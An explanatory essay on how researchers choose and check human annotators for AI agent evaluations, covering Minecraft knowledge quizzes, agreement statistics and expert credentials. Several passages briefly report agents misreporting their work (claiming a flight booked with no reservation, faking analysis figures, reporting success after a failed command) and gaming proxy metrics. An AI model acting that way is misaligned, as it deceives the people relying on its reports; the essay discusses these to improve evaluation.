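# Testing what human annotators know before they judge AI agents

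## Why people judge AI agents, and what they need to know to do it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a website or a code repository, to carry out a task. Each attempt produces a trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the agent saw and did, which people often watch as a video. Developers study trajectories to see whether an agent succeeded, to compare agents, and to choose examples for training new ones. A program can score many attempts, but a person has to judge the rest by watching or reading the trajectory. The people who do this are called annotators. Many are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

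A crowd worker judging an AI agent may never have played the game or used the software the agent is working in. Some researchers therefore give workers a short knowledge quiz on facts about the domain and accept judgements only from those who pass. Whether the quiz helps depends on what the task requires of annotators and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Tasks that no program can score

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, describe several tasks of this kind in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials from a world of blocks and build things with them. In one task the agent starts in a village, where it has to put up a house that matches the style of the existing ones and leave the village undamaged. The agent receives the picture on the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements, as a human player would. Written out, its trajectory is

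$$\tau = [s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_N, a_N]$$

where each state $s$ is one frame of video and each action $a$ is whatever the agent did with keyboard and mouse at that moment. The game produces twenty such pairs a second. Human players took about six and a half minutes over the house, so a single attempt comes to nearly 8,000 pairs.

No number in that record measures the quality of the house. To compute one, a programmer would have to define in advance every arrangement of blocks that counts as a house and which of those match the village, whose style varies with its biome (roughly, its climate zone). Comparing the result with a stored design would not work either, because the instructions asked human players to deviate slightly from the existing houses rather than copy one exactly. Milani and colleagues looked at rough substitutes, such as the number of right mouse clicks, which approximates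 the number of blocks a player places. They warn against using such counts as training targets because an agent can easily exploit them, for example by littering the village with blocks.

Office software poses the same difficulty. Automatic checks on agents that operate desktop programs and websites usually inspect something definite, such as the address of the final page, a record in a database or the contents of a file. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentHorizon* that such checks become hard to write when a task has several valid outcomes. Two correct spreadsheets may list their rows in different orders, and a logo can satisfy a request without matching a reference image. Many checks also need a live environment to inspect, so they cannot be applied to old recordings, as *OSReward* (2026) notes.

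A program that checks only the end result can also miss how the agent got there. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Checking the database would catch that, but not an agent that reached the right final state by breaking the task's rules, or one that wrote the desired figures into a file without doing the analysis. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of work across several kinds of software, therefore grades agents on the whole trajectory. The best runs on its tasks took a median of 76 tool calls and a maximum of 471, which is a lot for a person to read.

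Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but says they are slow, expensive and often require access to experts. The 3,049 judgements in *BEDD* took 273 hours of labour. Automated evaluators, which are models that score trajectories, can take over some of the work, but developers still need human judgements to check them against.

### When the picture misleads

Some wrong verdicts come from inattention. Lù and colleagues show a 115-step recording in which someone designs a logo. The logo was supposed to include a triangle but got a pentagon instead. The recolouring and export then went as requested, so the task looks like a success. Any adult can tell a pentagon from a triangle, so a reviewer who misses the error needed to look harder, and testing their knowledge of design software would not have helped. Domain knowledge matters when a reviewer examines the evidence carefully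 and still misreads it.

In Minecraft, for example, some blocks yield nothing unless the player breaks them with the right tool. According to Minecraft Wiki's *Coal Ore*, breaking coal ore by hand takes 15 seconds and yields nothing, while a wooden pickaxe takes 2.25 seconds and yields a piece of coal. Iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better, and a wooden one breaks the block but yields nothing. A newcomer might reasonably expect otherwise, since a player can break a tree trunk by hand and pick up a log. In *Block Destruction Indicator*, a post on the game's feedback site, a player complains that no visual or sound cue signals the wrong tool, so people can lose a valuable block without learning why.

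Suppose an annotator watches two one-minute videos of agents trying to collect coal. The left-hand agent punches out four blocks of coal ore, one every fifteen seconds. The right-hand agent spends most of the minute chopping a tree and making planks, a crafting table, sticks and finally a wooden pickaxe, which it uses to mine a single block just before the video ends. The right-hand agent now has one piece of coal and a tool that can get another every two or three seconds. The left-hand agent has no coal, and it has destroyed four blocks that a pickaxe would have turned into coal. An annotator who does not know that coal must be mined with a pickaxe counts four blocks against one and picks the left-hand agent. The only clue in that agent's video is that no coal appears in its inventory, and an annotator who does not expect a problem has little reason to check.

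The scene is invented, but people who work with Minecraft agents take the rule seriously. Milani and colleagues ask about it in their quiz for annotators, and *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) includes the rule for iron ore in a prompt for the agent, under the heading of facts that are "always true".

The village house task requires different knowledge. The agent receives its building materials at the start, so knowledge of ore hardly matters. An annotator has to recognise which blocks suit the village and which digging counts as damage. A player may level the ground to make room for a house, but taking animals out of an existing pen counts as harm. Some of this is knowledge of Minecraft, and the rest is knowledge of the task's rules, which a decent instruction sheet can supply but a general quiz about the game would not cover.

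### Comparing two attempts, or rating one

The annotators in *BEDD* watched two side-by-side videos of different agents attempting the same task from the same starting point. They chose the agent that did better overall, or called a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters justifying their choice. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two trajectories is better, as opposed to an absolute rating, which scores one trajectory on its own.

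Milani and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because the tasks are hard and an agent may complete only part of one. It is not clear what score a half-built house deserves, or how to make sure that two annotators mean the same thing by six out of ten. Choosing the better of two half-built houses is easier. However, the winner of a comparison may still have failed the task. One annotator, judging attempts to build a waterfall, preferred a player who had not finished over one who could not get up the mountainside, because the winner at least seemed to know how to move around.

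TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for video games, can turn such verdicts into a ranking. It gives every agent an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty, then ranks the agents by estimate. After each comparison, it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is a surprise. The margins start wide and shrink as results come in, and they show how firmly the comparisons support the ranking. In *GROOT* (2023), a paper on Minecraft agents, each contestant started at 25 with a margin of about 8.3. After 1,500 updates, the human stood at 34.2 ± 1.0 and the paper's own agent at 29.1 ± 0.9.

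### Agreement and correctness

An estimate with a narrow margin of error can still be wrong. Reliability is how far repeated judgements, or different annotators, give the same result. Validity is how far a judgement measures what researchers want it to measure. Suppose ten annotators watch the two coal videos, none of them knows the rule about ore, and all ten choose the left-hand agent. Their judgements are perfectly reliable but wrong, and hiring ninety more people like them would not change the verdict. Adding annotators helps with mistakes that differ from person to person, because those tend to cancel out, but not with a misconception that the annotators share.

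TrueSkill does not correct for errors that annotators share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives update formulas whose only inputs are the two agents' current estimates and margins, a fixed allowance for luck, and the identity of the winner. The margins shrink after every result. A thousand comparisons by people who all mistake hand-mining for progress would therefore put the wrong agent on top, and the small margins would make that ranking look precise.

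When two annotators disagree about whether an agent succeeded, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is still informative. Under Anthropic's guide, agreement is also a test of the task itself, because a good task is one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. Expertise matters here because two novices can also independently reach the same verdict for the same bad reason.

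Another problem with reported agreement is that some of it happens by chance. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It builds tests of agent behaviour from records of real use. Each test cuts a record off just before the original agent misbehaved, and a new model supplies the next turn. Two annotators from a group of eight gave each response an absolute rating from 0 to 5, without comparing it to other responses, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

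The two annotators agreed about pass or fail on 81.0% of the 84 responses in the comparison. Annotators passed only 16.7% of responses, so someone who marked every response a failure without reading any would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two annotators would reach if each gave out passes and failures at the usual rate but paid no attention to the response. With a pass rate of one in six, two such annotators would both pass a response with probability 1/6 × 1/6 and both fail it with probability 5/6 × 5/6. So $p_e$ = 1/36 + 25/36 = 0.7222. The observed agreement, to four places, is 0.8095, and therefore

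$$\kappa = \frac{0.8095 - 0.7222}{1 - 0.7222} = \frac{0.0873}{0.2778} \approx 0.31$$

which matches the value that Min and colleagues report. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these annotators covered about a third of the distance. The person who fails everything gets a kappa of exactly 0, despite the 83.3%. (The automated evaluator in *TraceDance*, a panel of three models, reached 0.40 against the same annotators.)

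The published percentages imply that both annotators marked 62 of the 84 responses as failing, both marked 6 as passing, and they disagreed on the other 16. Most of their agreement was therefore about failures. Of the 22 responses that at least one annotator passed, both passed only 6.

Loose scoring rules may well explain much of the disagreement, so not all of it should be blamed on annotators' ignorance. When annotators flagged defects in the scoring guides, by far their most common complaint was that the boundaries between adjacent scores were unclear. The one-point difference between a 3 and a 4 turns a failure into a pass, and 72.6% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The sample was favourable in at least one respect, because Min and colleagues compared scores only on the 84 of 100 test cases that both annotators had accepted as valid.

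A higher kappa would not have shown that the annotators were right, either. For example, annotators might be asked whether each agent made progress towards collecting coal in a set of videos where some agents punch ore and others stand idle. If they all mistook punching for progress, they would agree on every video and reach a kappa of 1.

A researcher therefore has to decide whom to trust. The researcher can quiz candidates on their knowledge, or check their training, experience or past work. Another option is to test the judging itself with a work-sample test, in which candidates judge examples whose correct answers are already known. The researcher can also admit everyone and give some people's verdicts more weight in the final result.

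## The case for a knowledge quiz: two Minecraft tests

A quiz is the simplest way to find out whether a candidate knows that mining coal requires a pickaxe, and it costs very little. A computer can mark tick-box answers, and each person takes the quiz only once, however many videos they go on to judge. In BASALT 2022, the contest behind the *BEDD* comparisons, 65 workers supplied 3,049 usable judgements at $3.75 per judgement. Each worker therefore made about 47 judgements and earned about $176 on average, so a quiz lasting a few minutes would add little to the total cost.

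With a quiz, researchers also don't have to rely on what candidates say about themselves. Candidates have a reason to claim they know Minecraft if the paid work requires it, and even honest people misjudge their own knowledge. For example, someone who has watched a nephew play for a weekend may sincerely feel familiar with the game.

Other researchers can inspect a published quiz and give it to their own annotators. The questions and pass mark also show readers roughly what the annotators knew, which a description such as "experienced players" leaves them to guess. But if the answers are published too, candidates can read them. Milani and colleagues printed theirs next to the questions, which helps readers but makes the same quiz less useful to the next team. A worker who takes a quiz unsupervised at home can also consult a wiki or a chatbot.

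None of this shows that a quiz picks the right people, because the questions are only a proxy for experience with the game. Nobody needs to know whether beef is edible in Minecraft to judge a waterfall. The researcher hopes that people who can answer the questions have played the game, and that people who have played it will also recognise a village, a cave or the wrong tool. A useful question is therefore easy for players but impossible for other people to work out.

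### Screening in the BASALT contest

BASALT 2022 was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its 63 teams built agents for four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning animals and building a village house. The annotators' verdicts decided who won the three main prizes of $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' account of the 2022 contest. They write that the previous year's contest relied on a small pool of hired contractors, and they mention no quiz for those people. For 2022 they moved to Mechanical Turk to get more annotators. An organiser can get to know a handful of contractors, but not workers who arrive through a platform, and so needs another way to choose annotators.

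The first requirement was that workers could preview the job only if they had completed at least 10,000 tasks on the platform and earlier clients had accepted at least 99% of their submissions. This selects people who are used to following instructions. It doesn't test whether they know Minecraft, since someone can build up such a record by transcribing receipts.

Workers who met that standard then took the Minecraft quiz, which a team member with long experience of the game had written. The job instructions also required at least five hours of play. Milani and colleagues describe no check on those hours, so the quiz was the only test of whether a worker knew the game.

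The quiz was meant to confirm "at least basic knowledge", and the questions are basic. One asks what a bed is for, and two of the right answers are that it makes the night pass faster and that it changes where a player comes back to life after dying. Another shows a picture of a creature and asks whether it is a creeper, beeper, leaper or reaper. Others ask which creatures can hurt a player, which items a player can eat, and which events release experience orbs, the small glowing balls that players collect to gain levels. One question covers the rule from the coal example by asking which of a log, a plank, coal ore and iron ore yield an item when a player mines them by hand. Only the log and the plank do.

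Most questions have several right answers, and candidates tick all that apply. Milani and colleagues used per-option scoring, which gives a point for each box that a candidate correctly ticks or leaves empty. Someone who ticks all four blocks in the mining question gets two points out of four, for the log and the plank. Candidates needed at least 65% of the points across the whole quiz to pass.

Hardly any of the quiz bears directly on the four tasks. None of the questions covers caves, fences, the food that lures a chicken into a pen, or the blocks that suit a desert village. But the contest had a practical reason to test general knowledge. The website assigned one of the four tasks at random for each job, so workers could not specialise, and a separate quiz for every task would have made the screening longer. The form gave annotators the task description and some example videos, which could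 supply some of the knowledge that the quiz did not test.

### Poor answers from people who had passed

The organisers spent $14,849.16 on the judgements. They had expected each one to take 15 minutes, which would have made the pay $15 an hour. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned nearly $44 an hour.

Milani and colleagues kept 3,049 answers and rejected 417, or 12% of the total, as low in quality. The rejected answers came from people with near-perfect records who had passed the quiz. The organisers found these answers by checking the written justifications for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. They also excluded workers who gave the same answer to every task.

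Pasting the same paragraph into every form is a sign of haste or bad faith, and a quiz on Minecraft facts does little to prevent it, because an expert player can do it as easily as a beginner. The 12% is therefore not the quiz's failure rate. The organisers say much of the help in filtering out poor answers came from the justifications.

Reading the justifications does not make up for a weak quiz either. An annotator who does not know the rule about coal might write, "The left player mined four blocks of coal while the right player wasted most of the video chopping a tree." The sentence is relevant and specific, and at 106 characters it clears the form's minimum of 100. A reader looking for duplicates and filler would accept it. The 3,049 remaining answers are therefore free of the most obvious carelessness, but they may still contain mistakes of this kind.

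Milani and colleagues picked one justification at random for each of the four tasks and concluded from them that the annotators were generally familiar with Minecraft. In one, the annotator praises a player for managing to build a house but objects to the type of block. A newcomer might miss that problem, though an attentive one might notice it, because the task description asked for a house in the style of the village. Four justifications out of 3,049 are too few to show how common ignorance of the game was.

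The change from 2021 is harder to interpret. Annotators called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and 37% across all four tasks in 2022, when the share ranged from 28% for finding a cave to 44% for the animal pen. A ranking needs decisive answers, and the screening may have helped produce them, because an annotator who cannot follow what is happening in a video may well call a draw. But the agents had also changed. The 2022 teams could start from a model that could already move around the Minecraft world, and Milani and colleagues report better performance than the year before. Better agents could also reduce the number of draws, since a draw is the right answer when both agents wander aimlessly. The organisers also warn that the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk may explain the difference.

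The contest had no comparison group, because Milani and colleagues collected no verdicts from workers who failed the quiz. They also do not report how many workers took the quiz or how many failed it, so the share of applicants it turned away is unknown.

### A quiz that everyone passed

A second Minecraft project does report how many people passed its quiz. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) present 3,452 small tasks for agents, such as mining stone or hunting a sheep, and a way to score attempts at them. They have revised the paper several times, and the quiz's purpose changed between versions.

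In the late 2024 version, the quiz opened a survey that asked players how difficult the tasks were. It had five questions with 25 options in total, and the pass mark was 75%. It partly overlapped with the BASALT quiz, which also had a question with wooden planks, iron ore and coal ore among its options. All 76 questionnaires passed.

The version for ICML, another machine-learning conference, appeared in 2025 and used the quiz to screen people who scored trajectories. Zheng and colleagues engaged 20 expert Minecraft players for an hour each, and again everyone passed the quiz. The players watched recordings of agents and of human players. They gave absolute ratings and also made pairwise comparisons, in which they could answer that one video was better, that the two were equal or that both were bad. Both kinds of judgement covered six aspects of the performance, including progress on the task,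 the use of materials and the agent's ability to notice its own errors. Zheng and colleagues used these judgements to check an automated evaluator.

The quiz suits *MCU* better than it suited BASALT. The *MCU* tasks include mining iron ore and diamond ore, crafting a clock, and making obsidian with water. Annotators have to know which pickaxe works to score an attempt at mining iron ore, and what the materials do to score how an agent uses them.

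Zheng and colleagues used the quiz only to decide whose answers to accept. The paper reports no weighting, so someone with a perfect score had no more influence on the results than someone who barely passed. The paper says the rest of each passing questionnaire was "considered". That wording, which might suggest some finer use of the scores, comes from the earlier survey, where it meant only that the researchers would then read the difficulty ratings.

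Nobody failed the test, so it screened no one out, but that may reflect who took it rather than a flaw in the test. People who answer a call for expert Minecraft players probably know the game, and the prospect of a quiz may have put off some who did not. Similar self-selection happened elsewhere in *BEDD*. Milani and colleagues hired contractors to play Minecraft and record their games. The advertisement said that no experience was necessary, but contractors without any did not stay in the job.

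Even so, a perfect pass rate has some value as documentation. It shows that each of these people scored at least 75% on a known set of questions, which is more specific than calling them "experts". How informative that is depends on how well someone who had never played would have scored.

### How far guessing gets

Neither paper reports what a guesser would score, so the figures that follow are calculations from the published pass marks and options.

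With per-option scoring, someone who flips a coin for every box will get about half of them right, so a pass mark of 65% is less demanding than it sounds. A candidate who knew the answer to only 30% of the boxes and flipped a coin for the rest would average 65%. A candidate would have to know half of the boxes to average 75%.

Pure guessing still fails nearly every time, because luck evens out over many boxes. On the *MCU* quiz, 75% of 25 is 18.75, so a pass takes 19 right answers. The chance that a coin-flipper gets at least 19 is

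$$P = \sum_{k=19}^{25} \binom{25}{k} \frac{1}{2^{25}} = \frac{245{,}506}{33{,}554{,}432} \approx 0.0073$$

or 0.73%, about one attempt in 137. Ticking every box does not work either. It scores about 15, because about 15 of the 25 options are correct.

The numbers for the *BEDD* quiz are a little less certain, because the text mentions eight questions but the figure that reproduces them has nine. The figure appears to have about 31 boxes, of which about 21 should be ticked. On that count, a candidate must mark 21 of the 31 boxes correctly to pass, and someone who flipped a coin for each box would pass 3.5% of the time.

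Ticking every box on this quiz also scores 21, or 68%, so a worker who did that without reading the questions would have narrowly passed. If the quiz that workers took had two more wrong options than this count, ticking everything would score 64% and fail. If one of the nine questions was missing, it would score between 63% and 74%, depending on which one. All of these scores are far too close to the pass mark, because two-thirds of the options are correct. With as many wrong options as right ones, ticking everything would score 50%.

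Real candidates neither flip coins nor tick everything. They use common sense, which for these quizzes is a more serious matter. Zombies are dangerous and bread is food in most games, as they are in most stories. Suppose that common sense gives a non-player the right answer to some of the boxes and that the person flips a coin for the others. The chance of passing then rises quickly:

| Boxes that common sense gets right | Chance of passing the *MCU* quiz (19 of 25) | Chance of passing the *BEDD* quiz (21 of 31) |
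|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 83% | 89% |

These odds affect how to interpret the perfect pass rate in *MCU*. Suppose five of the 76 questionnaires in the survey came from people who had never played. If common sense was enough for each of them to answer ten boxes correctly, the chance that all five would pass is about 0.3%, so the perfect pass rate would be good evidence that few such people took part. If it was enough for fifteen, the chance is 39%, and a perfect pass rate would be unsurprising even with five non-players. *MCU* does not report giving the quiz to people who had never played, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

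The published questions in *BEDD* allow a more concrete estimate. A careful adult who has never played Minecraft might tick the option that a bed makes the night go faster, since beds are for sleeping, but miss that it also changes where a player comes back to life and that making one takes an animal product. They might tick killing monsters as a source of experience but not mining coal, although both release orbs. In the question on mining by hand, they might wrongly assume that any block yields something once it breaks, and tick both ores along with the log and the plank.

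After that it gets easier. Zombies and creepers sound dangerous, unlike sheep, and apples, beef and bread are obviously food. Falling, drowning and burning can obviously kill, but the person leaves out being hit repeatedly with a stick, which is also correct, because it seems too silly. The person has never seen the creature in the picture but can choose "creeper" over "beeper", "leaper" and "reaper" because it is the only one of those names that appeared earlier in the quiz. Another picture shows a block, and the correct options are the planks and sticks that players can make from it. The last picture shows a block that is evidently water. The person correctly ticks that it puts out flames, misses that it breaks a fall, and wrongly ticks that it relieves thirst.

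| Question | Boxes to tick | Boxes to leave empty | Non-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a bed is for | 3 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| What releases experience orbs | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| What yields an item when mined by hand | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Which creatures can hurt a player | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| What a player can eat | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| How a player can die | 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| The name of the creature in the picture | 1 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
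| What the first pictured block can make | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| What the second pictured block does | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| **Total** | **21** | **10** | **23 of 31** |

The total is 74%, two boxes more than a pass requires. This person is invented. Some real non-players would do worse, particularly if they hurried, and others would guess right about the ore. But this person passes without a lucky streak, despite making eight mistakes, including a complete misunderstanding of how mining works.

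A higher pass mark would help a little. If the contest had used the *MCU* quiz's 75% pass mark, passing would have required 24 of the 31 boxes to be correct. Someone who ticked every box would clearly fail, a coin-flipper's chance of passing would drop from 3.5% to 0.17%, and the careful non-player would fall one box short. Better questions would probably help more. The non-player scored nine out of ten on the questions about food, dangerous creatures and ways to die, so those questions do little to separate players from non-players. The same person scored only six out of eleven on beds, orbs and mining by hand, which anyone who has spent a few evenings in the game would have come across.

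### Marking whole questions instead of boxes

Another remedy is all-or-nothing marking, which gives a point for a question only if every box in it is right. This removes most of the credit for partial knowledge. With nine questions and a pass mark of 65%, a candidate needs six points. The careful non-player gets four questions right (the creatures, the food, the name in the picture and the first block) and fails. Ticking every box earns only three points, from the questions in which every option is correct. Someone who flips a coin for each box passes about once in 20,000 attempts.

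The stricter rule also excludes people who know the game. With per-option scoring, a decent player who has a 90% chance of being right on any given box fails the *BEDD* quiz about once in 8,000 attempts. With all-or-nothing marking, one mistake in a four-box question loses the whole point, and the player has only a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting all four boxes right. Over the nine questions, the player has about a 28% chance of scoring below the six points needed to pass.

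Which error matters more depends on the supply of candidates. A contest that needs thousands of judgements from an open platform can perhaps reject some good players and still have enough left, but a project with twenty volunteers can't spare them. In this example, a pass mark of five out of nine would be a reasonable compromise, since it would admit the decent player 90% of the time and still reject the non-player's sheet.

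Neither way of marking guarantees that an annotator knows any particular fact. Someone who answers everything else correctly but believes that players can mine ore by hand scores 29 out of 31 (94%) with per-option scoring and eight out of nine with all-or-nothing marking. This annotator passes easily in both cases, but picks the wrong agent when shown the two coal videos. The misconception was close to harmless for BASALT's four tasks, because none of them depended on collecting ore. In *MCU*, it would undermine every judgment of an agent that tries to mine iron ore by hand. A researcher whose tasks depend on such a rule could fail anyone who gets that question wrong, whatever their total score.

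## The case for choosing annotators by training and experience

A nine-question quiz can check whether a candidate knows the rule about ore, but judging a long coding trajectory may require dozens of facts and skills that nobody could list in advance. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people check such trajectories against one written requirement at a time. In one example, a user asks an agent to paste a secret key from a file, and the requirement forbids the agent from quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The agent rightly refuses to paste the key, but it fails the requirement because it cites a hidden rule to explain the refusal.

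The coding trajectories had up to 180 turns. Under the guidelines, annotators were not to count a plan as an action, and had to look at what each tool call (a request by the agent to run a command or program) had returned. An annotator who cannot read a Linux error message will miss that a command failed, and may then believe the agent when it reports success twenty turns later.

Two people who both pass a short quiz can differ greatly in how much of a long trajectory they understand. Suppose that following one trajectory takes 30 pieces of knowledge. A developer who knows 99% of such things will know all 30 in 74% of trajectories (0.99³⁰), while a hobbyist who knows 90% will know all 30 in only 4%. On a ten-question quiz about the same material, with a pass mark of nine, the developer would pass almost every time, but the hobbyist would also pass 74% of the time. These numbers are invented,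 and many gaps in knowledge would not change a verdict.

Someone with years of experience in a field has learned far more than ten questions can test, and has been wrong and had to find out why. Guessing is also less of a problem, since a candidate can guess on a quiz that zombies are dangerous but cannot get through four years as a software developer that way. The researcher also does not have to write and test a separate quiz for every field, which matters in a project that covers dozens of occupations.

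### From students to professionals

In 2023 the *GROOT* team set much lower requirements for its annotators. The judges were fifteen students from its Minecraft project group, though the paper's main text gives the number as ten. Their experience ranged from a few hours to several years, but each student made 100 of the 1,500 comparisons behind the ranking.

Written criteria partly made up for the difference in experience. The criteria for building a snow golem ranked attempts from worst to best: no blocks placed, one kind of block placed, both kinds placed, and a finished golem. Someone with three hours of play can apply that scale. But if both agents place both kinds of block and neither finishes the golem, the scale can't separate them, and the verdict depends on what the annotator knows about the game.

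*PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating realistic customer questions that a shopping agent answers badly. Three annotators who worked at e-commerce platforms and had experience developing shopping agents scored 30 of the agent's answers for helpfulness, and the researchers used these scores to check an automated evaluator. Experts with the same background rated 300 customer questions for realism and relevance. Lu and colleagues treat this experience as sufficient qualification and report no test of it.

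Peng and colleagues required annotators to have at least an undergraduate education. For coding trajectories, they also expected annotators to understand technical English, Python, Linux, tool calls and work on whole code repositories. They then held a trial in which five professional annotation teams competed to judge the coding work and four competed to judge research reports written by agents. Each team judged a pilot set, and the most accurate team in each field got the job, both with accuracy above 90%.

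The pilot was useful because five teams had offered to do the same skilled work and the researchers needed a way to choose between them. But a pilot score of 90% is less impressive if the pilot resembled the final coding set, where agents satisfied 698 of the 843 requirements. An annotator who marked every requirement as satisfied would score 83% on that set. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the accuracy on satisfied requirements and the accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so that annotator would score 50%. The hired coding team's balanced accuracy against the final labels was 94.76%.

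OpenAI set stricter requirements for the professionals who wrote the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. The task writers needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants as task writers for the full set. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the graders as additional experts in the relevant occupation, but don't say whether the graders went through the same steps.

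Software developers had a narrower job in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems for agents. A program scores the agents by running tests on their code, so the annotators judged the problems instead. They looked for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct solution. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled, and received detailed feedback during the process.

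Medicine has some of the most demanding credentials. For HealthBench, a test of chatbots rather than agents, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written scoring guide, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations between clinicians and models. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

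### Taking people at their word

A résumé is only a claim until somebody checks it. The BASALT organisers, for example, required workers to have played for five hours but relied on the workers' own reports. Such claims are least reliable when the skill is rare among applicants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers on a platform are Python developers. All 50 say so, and so does one in ten of the others, because the work pays well. Then 145 people claim the skill, and 95 of them, about two-thirds, do not have it.

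Now suppose the researcher also gives the claimants a test that 90% of developers and 20% of other people pass. The panel then has 45 developers and 19 others, so 70% of it is qualified. If the researcher had ignored the claims and tested all 1,000 workers, 45 developers and 190 others would have passed, and only 19% of the panel would be qualified. Even a fairly unreliable claim is therefore useful when a test follows it, and the test is much more useful when most of the people taking it plausibly have the skill.

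The example assumes that people who exaggerate do no better on the test than people who don't. In practice, those who exaggerate may know a little Python, which would help them pass. Interviews and background checks deal with false claims more directly, but they are practical only when each annotator will do a lot of work.

### Credentials that miss the job

Annotators can have real experience that doesn't suit the judgment they are asked to make. The experts in *PQR* knew how to build shopping agents, which qualified them well to spot evasive answers. It is less clear that they were better than an ordinary online shopper at rating whether a question sounded like something a shopper would type. Their agreement on realism was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.58, and their kappa on relevance was 0.42.

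The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified knew Python, but not necessarily the 12 software projects the problems came from. OpenAI gave them time to get familiar with each project. As a safeguard, three developers reviewed every problem separately, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems that had passed the 2024 review. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw they raised. This process found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. A single objection would have removed any of these in 2024, so all three original reviewers must have missed the flaw or thought it minor each time.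 That amounts to about 246 separate reviews by developers who had the credential and had passed the entry test.

In one of these problems, the tests fail unless the agent's code contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. Any Python developer can understand why that is unfair once they notice it, but noticing it requires comparing the tests with the description line by line, which takes patience more than expertise.

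The 59.4% probably overstates the flawed share of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are likely to be in that group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The people who found the flaws were experienced engineers, like the original annotators, so the audit does not show that expertise is useless. More of them examined each problem, and they could treat a strong model's repeated failures as a clue, which nobody could do in 2024.

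### Qualified people who disagree

Physicians often disagree with one another about AI answers. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, uses 29,511 HealthBench judgements to compare physicians with their colleagues and with an automated evaluator. For each judgement, two to five physicians labelled whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion. Physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues on macro F1, which weights both labels equally and reaches 1 when every label matches. The automated evaluator, the model Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against the same physicians.

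The graders in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who chose win, loss or tie at random, with equal chances, would reach 56% on that measure, so the professionals were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that its GPT-5 model had lost to a human, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work.

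Ignorance is probably not the main reason Patwardhan and colleagues' graders disagreed. They judged style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and two good accountants can prefer different spreadsheets. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on taste or on missing information, and left their annotators with yes-or-no questions. Their two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.81. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but asking clear questions may improve agreement as much as choosing annotators with impressive credentials.

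AI progress has also made it harder to rely on annotators' qualifications. GPT-5.4 beat human doctors on HealthBench Professional even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A doctor can often recognise a good answer without being able to write it, particularly with time to check the sources. But when the model is right and the doctor would have made a mistake, the doctor may mark the correct answer as wrong.

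### Small panels and large bills

Experts are scarce, so expert panels tend to be small. With three annotators, one person's odd habit affects a third of the ratings. Lu and colleagues' experts discussed each of the 30 answers until they agreed on a score, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text refers to a majority vote. Discussion can correct a mistake, but it also lets one confident person persuade the other two, and it leaves no independent scores for calculating agreement.

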